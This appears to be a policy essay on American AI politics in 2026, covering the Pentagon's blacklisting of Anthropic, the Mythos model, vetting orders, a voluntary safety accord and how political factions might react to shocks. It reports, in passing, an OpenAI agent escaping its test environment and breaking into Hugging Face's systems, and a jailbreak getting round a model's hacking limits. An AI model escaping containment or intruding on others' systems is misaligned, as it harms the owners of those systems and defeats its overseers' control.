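In February 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out over the terms of their military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats.

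In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

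Neither side changed its position, but the dispute shows how a government can make a position harder to hold. Officials had likewise treated Oppenheimer's reservations as a reason to distrust him. The United States went to war with Iran at about the same time, which may have made the Pentagon less patient with a supplier's conditions, but the disagreement was about contract terms and could have happened in peacetime.

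Because of Mythos, the government soon found its blacklisting of Anthropic inconvenient. By the end of April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies work around it and use the company's newest models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### Mythos and the White House

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because hackers could have used it to attack power grids, banks or hospitals. The company gave access to the government and to selected companies that maintain important software, so that they could repair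 the flaws first.

The administration responded within weeks. On 30 April it blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for an executive order to have the government examine new models before release, which an early draft would have made mandatory. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, under Biden. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the plan to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, objected that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

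Mythos very probably caused this change. The same president was in office, and his administration had been moving the other way for 15 months, dismantling most of what Biden had built. The usual objection to claims about shocks, that they only speed up an existing trend, is therefore hard to make here.

The kind of danger also made the new policy easier to adopt, because officials who dismissed talk of AI ending human life could still worry about an attack on the banking system. The administration could also present the policy as cybersecurity. The Reagan administration had accepted SEMATECH on much the same grounds. Security arguments usually help those who want more of a technology, but here they supported restraint.

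### The order that Trump postponed

Trump invited technology executives to the White House for 21 May 2026 to watch him sign the order. He called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the guests were already in the air. He told reporters that he had not liked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead, saying "we're leading China, we're leading everybody".

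David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had telephoned him, as had Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks had attended briefings that week and indicated that he would not oppose the plan, but then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and that a later administration could make it compulsory. An unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the order "just something doomers wanted".

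Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, but Musk lobbied against it. His company had signed a testing agreement with the government two weeks earlier, so he may have objected less to testing than to a formal system with a waiting period. The order also put some of the investors who had helped elect Trump in an awkward position. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, recalls that Marc Andreessen had said Biden's much lighter scheme would impose "tyranny" worse than that of the Communists and Fascists.

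Trump's voters were more open to regulation than his donors. Days before the planned ceremony, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter asking him to require tests of powerful models. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favored government testing before release. Inside the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted Trump to sign the order.

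The order Trump rejected was very mild. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that most of the draft concerned the government's own computer systems. The part about AI companies was voluntary and stated that nothing in it authorized a mandatory licence. They thought that without the order the government would still be involved in AI, but officials would deal with companies case by case and improvise if a dangerous model appeared.

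Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Its text, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
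3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found only two notable differences from the May draft. The period of access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary gained a role. Sacks now praised the order. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), a post on a conservative site, his reason was that it expressly ruled out a licensing system. But the May draft had ruled one out in the same words. He may have cared mainly about the 90-day period, or he may have seen that Trump was going to sign some version of the order.

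### A voluntary system that companies could not refuse

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to tell Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was already on sale to the public. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was the first known American use of export controls for this purpose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it therefore had to shut off both models for everyone.

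The government gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the limits that stop Fable from helping with hacking. It replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic belonged to the AI safety coalition, and while objecting to this restriction it repeated that it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

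Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, was just as critical from the other side. He said the vetting was clearly "not voluntary at all" and that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic" (quoted in R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026).

The quarrel with Anthropic may well have made the government harsher, but it can't explain everything. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to. The administration approved a general launch on 8 July. Restrictions on Anthropic had begun to ease by then. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June.

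In August the administration finished the detailed framework that the order required but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relied on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". It did not cover Chinese models, whose makers had no such wish, and it placed no limits on open models after their release. Groups on the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the large companies had seen the rules, while most open-source developers had not.

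In October, Adam Conner followed his August article for the Center for American Progress with *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether American companies could share those models with allied governments. Conner is a critic of the administration, but Thierer, who shares few of his political views, had reached nearly the same conclusion in June.

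This was only a partial reversal, because the administration's decisions changed a great deal but its stated position hardly did. It had taken office promising to remove constraints on AI developers, and within 18 months it was deciding when companies could release their best models. Yet the June order itself opens by praising the removal of regulation. In most of the earlier cases, a party's stated position changed before its decisions or at the same time. The secrecy probably helped, since Trump could review models without admitting to his supporters in the industry that he regulated them. The change is also easy to undo, because no law requires it.

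### China and the September accord

In July an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in the following weeks. By September, 55 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought it would be good to slow AI development.

Trump answered the critics on 21 September by comparing the fear that AI would kill people to worries about climate change, which he also considers false. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote, adding that the country was ahead of China and that he would keep it there. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the post and notes that officials regularly bring up China when they argue against rules. Bessent, who had supported the order in May, now told Congress that the best protection was to make AI companies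 legally liable for harm. Barack Obama objected that nobody relies on lawsuits alone to make airlines or medicines safe.

The China argument is the same one Trump gave in May, and China had done nothing new either time. He was also saying that America was winning, so he was defending a lead rather than responding to a shock that had exposed a weakness. This argument can be made at any time, because being ahead is a reason not to slow down, and falling behind would be a stronger one.

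On 25 September the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, and four days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House to sign an agreement with Trump. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed too, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

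- monitoring of models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Under the text, laws might eventually follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

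The companies' break-ins probably led to the accord, since it names unintended hacking directly, but the midterm elections were also five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a backlash against data centers that was already a problem for Republican candidates. At the signing, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly. The accord changed the administration's language more than its policy, but it had some practical effect. In early December the White House said the six companies would set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

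Positions within the industry moved further. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Four months earlier, Musk had lobbied against a voluntary 90-day review. If he now supports a binding law, that would be a reversal, plausibly caused by the break-ins. So far he has only endorsed a call, which commits him to little while rivals carry on as before. Sacks has not changed his position. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules to hold back its competitors, and in November 2026 he said the same of Amodei's proposals.

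### The midterms and the House caucus

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. WilmerHale, a law firm, reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races, and found that the industry's campaign groups did badly while the pro-safety ones did well. The $200 million brought a poor return, but the industry's groups mostly backed the governing party's candidates and would have lost anyway in a year when voters turned against that party. Strong AI laws are now more likely, but they still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

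Most of this change comes from officeholders being replaced. Republicans who stay in office and change their minds would be better evidence of conversion, and there are a few possible cases. On 19 November, 26 members of the House founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of them were Republicans, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, one of the three co-chairs. Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) reports that the founders gave the summer's break-ins as their reason for acting.

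Seven House Republicans joining the caucus is notable given the White House's opposition to regulation, but they are only about 3 percent of the party's House members. Joining a caucus is also a weak commitment. The founders promised "targeted" measures that would not endanger innovation, which leaves them plenty of room to oppose any particular bill. A recorded vote on testing or licensing would be much stronger evidence of their positions. The caucus's press release cited a poll in which 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to manage AI, so neither has yet established itself as the party voters trust on the issue. A shock could still move either party toward or away from regulation.

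### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the government first, but they did not name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, which aim to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

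The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies announced restrictions on who could see the findings but did not announce a pause.

It is remarkable for an intelligence agency to ask AI companies to stop a line of research, but most of the AI safety coalition wants a different kind of restraint. Secrecy about a dangerous ability can look at first like a limit on developing it. The NSA has good reasons to want such discoveries for itself and to keep them from others. Truman's limits on public discussion of the hydrogen bomb, for example, did not slow the work on it.

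People have already drawn opposite lessons from the findings. The findings show that American models can threaten the security of everyone who uses the internet, which is a reason for caution. They also suggest that a Chinese model could find the same weaknesses, which is a reason to find and repair them first. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, made a version of the second argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wanted careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The Franck Report started from almost the same premise and called for an international agreement.

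## Arguing from these cases to AI safety coalitions

A war or a rival's breakthrough would probably give both sides of the AI debate new arguments, as the cryptography findings did. It would also weaken some of the AI safety coalition's reasons for wanting limits much more than others.

### The factions in AI politics

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists six groups that shape American AI policy. The table adds a seventh, the uncommitted politicians, who make up the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*.

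| Faction | Who belongs to it | What it cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Investors and executives such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks | Growth, few rules, one federal law in place of state laws |
| AI safety | Researchers, campaigners, Anthropic and its staff | Preventing a catastrophe through binding rules on the leading developers |
| AI ethics | Academics and left-leaning critics | Bias, the treatment of data workers and other present harms |
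| AI populists | Unions, technology workers, Democratic donors | Who controls AI |
| MAGA populists | Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley and many Trump voters | Jobs, children, religion, distrust of large technology companies |
| Pragmatists | People who draft bills | Legislation that can pass |
| Uncommitted Republicans | Most of the party's elected politicians | Business and growth, with some attention to angry voters |

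People who worry mainly about China do not form a faction of their own. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China and uses that aim to argue for opposing policies. Safety advocates say rules build trust and so speed up adoption, while the tech right says rules slow companies down. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, want to sell advanced chips to Chinese customers, but the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which are friendly to AI and hostile to Beijing, oppose the sales. Some security conservatives have joined pro-family groups and populists against the tech right, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*. They joined because they fear Chinese influence in AI, so they are among the most likely to leave the alliance in a crisis with China.

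*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates between those who want developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. Much of the dispute is about Anthropic. Its critics see it as building the technology it warns about. Its defenders, Justen writes, think that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary safety research and press its competitors to match its commitments. This may be the coalition's most important disagreement in a security crisis, because those who want responsible developers to stay ahead already regard winning a race as a safety measure.

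Anthropic is also a major funder of the movement. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, part of a campaign network that backed candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterms. Gage reports that the network's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so the result is weak evidence about AI, but it leaves the movement short of Republican allies.

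In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries that the alliance that defeated the 2025 ban on state AI laws is "almost impossibly broad". Its members could agree to block a bill, but most, such as unions and child safety groups, would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte offered roughly that trade in a draft bill in June 2026. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Such an alliance could hold together fairly well against a bad bill after a shock, but it would struggle to agree on a bill of its own.

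### Would a shock turn safety supporters towards speed?

The argument that it would has five premises:

1. The shock convinces people that a rival's AI threatens their country.
2. They think that faster AI development at home would reduce the threat.
3. They think that safety measures slow development enough to matter.
4. They come to fear the rival more than they fear AI.
5. Politicians who reach these conclusions are free to change position.

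Convincing people of the threat may be the easy part of building a coalition. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. It also found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead as to say the United States was, though many were unsure. News of a Chinese lead might therefore frighten voters less than officials, who keep saying that America is winning.

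It is less obvious that frightened people would want faster AI, since they could instead ask for tighter controls on chip exports, which slow the rival and already have the support of many safety advocates. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the idea that speed brings security. He says it assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Against the first assumption, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.

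That figure supports his argument less than he suggests. If leads last only months, dropping the rules gains little, but a few months' delay from keeping them could also lose the lead altogether. The argument therefore depends on how much a short lead matters. Abiri thinks it matters very little, while people who expect AI to speed up its own development think a few months could be decisive.

Some safety measures would set a country back in the AI race more than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. This is probably right about testing, reporting and outside audits, but it can't be right about a long pause by one country, which would deliberately give up a lead. In a crisis, supporters of testing could keep their position without feeling that they were endangering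 their country, but supporters of a pause would find that much harder unless the rival paused too.

Polls suggest that most Americans currently put safety above speed. Gallup found that 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while nine percent wanted to put speed first. It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership and so had no obvious reason to want that result. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose careful development and two in ten chose speed to stay ahead of countries like China. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that likely voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban.

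However, a preference measured before a crisis can be widespread but weak. Leicht observed in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* in 2025 that safety rules polled well but voters hardly mentioned AI safety among their priorities. Concern has grown since then. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, although data centers may account for much of that.

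A foreign threat gives people who fear losing control of AI no reason to fear it less, but they could still want their own country to have the technology first, as Bethe did with the hydrogen bomb in 1951.

Politicians also differ in how freely they can change position. If Karol is right that leaders move most easily where no organized group has a strong stake, a senator who promised parents stricter rules on chatbots could not easily drop them in response to events in Taiwan. A senator with only a general worry about catastrophe would have fewer people to answer to. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for security conservatives and for safety advocates who want responsible developers to lead, and much weaker for the populists.

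### Would a shock strengthen controls?

The rival argument starts from the claim that the harm safety advocates fear is itself a security threat. It has four premises:

1. The shock shows officials that AI itself can endanger the country.
2. They respond by limiting AI, as well as repairing the damage.
3. The limits they choose reduce the harms that safety advocates fear.
4. The limits outlast the crisis.

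Mythos and the break-ins of summer 2026 have already persuaded many officials that AI can be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race itself is the danger, because automated warfare would make crises harder to manage, governments might automate nuclear decisions while fearing that the balance of power was shifting, and humanity could lose control of AI altogether. If this is right, a rival's advance is a reason to negotiate. The Franck Report made a similar argument in 1945.

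Leicht thinks officials will certainly respond with limits. In *Locked Down* he predicts that they will abandon their commitment to open markets once the danger is visible enough, and that some new control will remain after each overreaction, even if officials partly retreat. He also explains that the government has more power over AI than it had over encryption in the 1990s because AI depends on large data centers, advanced chips and nervous investors, which all depend on the government's goodwill.

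The third premise, that these limits would reduce the harms safety advocates fear, is the weakest. A government can decide who may use a model and still train the next one as fast as it can. Truman did much the same with the hydrogen bomb. Both arguments could therefore be right, with the state tightening access to AI while speeding up its development. After a shock that involves a rival, this seems the most likely result.

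Leicht also doubts that security agencies would judge safety well. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the investigation. He would trust an intelligence agency much less with that job, and he wants Congress to act before the next emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act in a hurry and gave most of the new power to the executive branch. Most of the law's surveillance powers outlasted the emergency, which supports the fourth premise, though the controls that last might not be ones safety advocates like.

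Other critics think the language of security has already lowered safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and some AI safety organizations of using talk of an arms race and of extinction to excuse weak testing of military AI. Their best evidence is the history of nuclear engineering, where the Cold War arms race did not force Americans to give up strict standards. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped to found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should never cause more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that society, not engineers, should decide what risk was acceptable.

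This is a good reply to anyone who says that competition with China rules out careful testing. It is less fair to the many safety advocates who want stricter limits than the government does. Khlaaf and Myers West also rely partly on the claim that AI performs badly, which was stronger in 2025 than it is now.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a related complaint about rules that define dangerous AI by the computing power used to train it. It argues that such rules give the companies that own the infrastructure more power to set the agenda, with national security as the justification. Leicht makes a more tactical objection, that renaming AI safety "AI security" without changing the policies does not fool politicians, who soon notice that the same people are making the same demands.

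### The Iraq War and the faction with a plan

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has compared a future AI crisis with the American decision to invade Iraq. Starting in 1997, a think tank called the Project for the New American Century argued for removing Saddam Hussein, but George W. Bush campaigned for president on a "humble" foreign policy and opposed nation-building. Among his officials, Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to use American power to topple hostile regimes, while Colin Powell's State Department was cautious. National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice focused mostly on Russia and China.

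Iraq had no part in the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the attacks made officials fear much worse ones. Wargames in which terrorists killed millions of Americans with smallpox had especially alarmed Cheney. People who had wanted for years to remove Saddam could now argue that a hostile state that had made chemical weapons was too dangerous to leave alone. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found that Iraq had no active weapons programs.

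Shlegeris draws several lessons from this. One faction among several became dominant because the shock roughly fitted its worldview. Officials led and the public followed. The response went far beyond the people who carried out the attacks, and the government executed it terribly. An AI disaster that fell well short of extinction might likewise open the way to measures that now seem extreme, and perhaps bring to power people who fear an AI takeover. They might then choose bad policies or carry them out badly.

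The comparison is useful but probably less encouraging for safety advocates than it looks. Cheney and Rumsfeld were already in office on September 11, and Congress had made removing Saddam official American policy in 1998. Justen notes that neither the AI safety nor the AI ethics camp held power in Trump's White House. After a shock, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the tech right would all have easier access to the president than either camp.

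A plan is not enough either. The State Department had run a large project on how to govern Iraq after Saddam, and the Pentagon mostly ignored it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes detailed crisis plans for a single American-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. If the project paused because catastrophe was imminent, it would tell China, offer verifiable evidence if possible, and seek a non-proliferation treaty. Other plans would cover threats of attack by a nuclear-armed rival and compelling evidence that China was about to reach AGI first. These are sensible things to prepare for, but no such project exists to carry out the plans.

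### A war over Taiwan

Forecasts of AI progress often leave out the possibility of a war over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, criticizes the AI Futures Project, a leading forecasting group, for not mentioning conflict in its overall forecasts, and calls for forecasts that assume a war. A few people have made rough attempts, which are more useful on chips than on politics. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that war would slow AI in both the United States and China, because trade would stop and each side might attack the other's power grids and computer networks. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* adds an invasion to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario and suggests that American leaders might give the leading company its competitors' computers, which would multiply its computing power by 2.5.

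The war would cut off most of the world's advanced chips, and Americans would see this as proof that their country lacked chip plants. Uncommitted Republicans and many Democrats would probably come to support whatever built plants fastest. Opposition to data centers also looks vulnerable. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, but Taylor's theory of creative insecurity predicts that a government facing an outside threat will override such resistance. But the chip shortage would also leave fewer data centers worth building, at least at first.

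Democrats might divide. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) already expected the party to fracture over AI because so many different kinds of Democrat won in November. The safety camp would divide too, between those who wanted a cautious American company to win and those who thought wartime was the worst possible time to race. MAGA populists are harder to predict. Woolf notes that they were angry at Trump over the June 2025 strikes on Iran, so many of them might oppose the war. Their objections to AI also have little to do with China.

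A war could weaken AI safety in the armed forces without any political party changing its position. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that urgency and scarcity in smaller wars could lead armies to deploy AI systems that nobody had made safe. They call this "plausible but highly conditional", because it depends on how much the safety measures reduce performance and how much commanders value reliable weapons. The same pressure would exist in a larger war.

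Military AI would probably get more money and less scrutiny, but it is much less certain that civilian safety rules would fall. The Iran war had no clear effect on American AI policy, though a war involving a major chip producer might have a larger one.

### Proof that a rival leads

Debris in the air proved the Soviet bomb test in 1949, but a lead in AI would be much harder to prove. Companies keep their best models private, tests measure only some abilities, and a government that thinks it is behind may hide its evidence. Officials might argue for months over whether China led, giving politicians time to pick the evidence that suited them. Leaders can also act on threats that do not exist, as Soviet leaders did in 1927 and American leaders did in 2003.

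If the evidence did persuade people, safety advocates who want responsible developers to lead would be the most likely to change their position, since their strategy fails if a Chinese company leads. Some would probably support public money, pooled computing power and fewer delays for Anthropic or a similar company. Those who want everyone to stop would still call for a treaty, much as Fermi and Rabi did.

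*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan because it seemed designed to lock in American dominance. In their account, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China would have similar grounds to suspect an American proposal made just after America had fallen behind, so an agreement would be hard to get.

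The tech right would demand speed, but it might split over the state's role. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes political control of AI on principle, while companies that wanted military contracts would probably accept a good deal of such control. The populists would most likely keep their position, as they did over the ban on state AI laws soon after DeepSeek's success. But that success was a small shock, and a real Chinese lead would test them far more severely. We can be moderately confident about who would change position first, but not at all confident about how many would follow.

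### An AI-enabled attack

Leicht doubts that the public would blame AI if terrorists or hackers used it to shut down a power grid or spread a disease. He argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that the explanation for a blackout would come long after the blackout itself, so politicians would tighten cybersecurity and leave the AI models alone. With a disease, the delay could be longer. He writes that serious discussion of whether Covid had escaped from a laboratory began only years after the pandemic started killing people, and that it did not lead to reasonable precautions.

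Events in 2026 cast doubt on two of Leicht's other claims. He argues that near misses change little because they rarely make national headlines, but that summer's break-ins did limited damage and still helped to produce a White House accord and a House caucus. He also argues that only the first shock matters much, because everyone has taken a position by the time the second arrives, but American policy changed after Mythos and again after the break-ins. He may still be right about a terrorist attack, since AI companies disclosed the 2026 incidents themselves and a terrorist group would have no reason to.

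Kempkey and colleagues think AI is likely to make terrorist attacks more frequent and more successful. They are less sure that it will make each attack much worse, because carrying one out still takes materials and skill. A moderately destructive attack is therefore more likely than a catastrophic one, and it would probably lead to restrictions on who can use advanced models. Uncommitted Republicans would accept the restrictions quickly, as the administration did after Mythos. The tech right would split, because its members who want anyone to be able to download and alter models would lose the most. Safety advocates would stay united but argue about whether to accept control by intelligence agencies.

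New surveillance might create a different alliance. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was already looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on it. If the attackers had used a Chinese model, however, the attack would show both a danger and a lack, and the politics would be more like those after a rival's breakthrough.

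| Faction | War over Taiwan | Proof that a rival leads | AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Holds | Splits over the state's role | Splits over open models |
| AI safety | Splits | Splits, with some conversions | Holds, but argues over who should be in control |
| AI ethics | Holds | Holds | Holds, and resists surveillance |
| AI populists | Split over data centers | Hold | Hold |
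| MAGA populists | Hold on AI, split over the war | Mostly hold | Hold |
| Pragmatists | Follow Congress | Follow Congress | Write rules on access |
| Uncommitted Republicans | Convert towards speed | Convert towards speed | Convert towards controls |
| Confidence | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate |

### Objections to arguing from these cases

Most of these cases attract attention because somebody changed position, so they are good evidence of how reversals happen but poor evidence of how often. For example, if there had been 100 shocks and ten reversals, nine of which followed a shock, only nine percent of shocks would have led to a reversal. Germany's Greens in 2022 and the encryption alliance in 2001 are useful because they mostly kept their positions, but they aren't a random sample either. A better test would list every security shock in a group of countries over a century and record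 what each party did afterwards.

Shocks also often achieve less than people remember. *The Option Space* points out that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 led to new AI safety institutes and many open letters, but no binding international agreement. *Warning shots*, by someone who has followed the issue for more than 15 years, argues that limits on AI do not require a catastrophe, because concern has been growing without one, and very fast since the start of 2026.

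Unlike the atomic bomb, which governments built, AI is being built by private companies. According to *Soft Nationalization*, the frontier AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, so a new Manhattan Project is unlikely and gradual government control is more plausible. The events of 2026 fit that prediction well. Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests asking who has custody of the models, who can release them and who makes the final decisions. These questions are more useful than asking who owns the company.

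This difference weakens the comparison with the atomic scientists more than the comparison with manufacturers in 1816 or chipmakers in 1987, who were private and lobbied for help. It also means that a single company can change the coalition. If Anthropic decided after a shock that speed mattered most, the safety movement could lose a large donor and its main example of a cautious developer at once.

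AI also changes faster than the other technologies did. Almost three years passed between Truman's decision and the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, which gave opponents time to regroup, and the Jeffersonians changed their minds over about a decade. The White House reversed part of its AI policy within weeks of Mythos. In a fast crisis, the views of the people already in office therefore matter far more than those of their possible successors. Leaders could probably move faster on AI than they did in the earlier cases, leaving their parties less time to stop them.

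Nuclear analogies also have problems. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the same differences between the two technologies cited repeatedly. Software is harder to track than uranium, private firms play a much larger role in AI, progress is faster, and no event has united governments about the danger as Hiroshima did. She still thinks the analogy is useful because it helps people describe strategic problems precisely, recognize approaches that have failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily.

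That defense works better for designing policy than for predicting politics. A failed plan can teach a useful lesson even if the technologies differ, but predicting that today's AI researchers will behave like Bethe requires their situation to resemble his. It does in one respect, since both had to decide whether to help build something they feared because somebody else might build it first. But Bethe's government could tell him whether the Soviets had the bomb, and he could return to Cornell if he disliked the answer, while many AI researchers own shares in the company whose next model they would be helping to delay.
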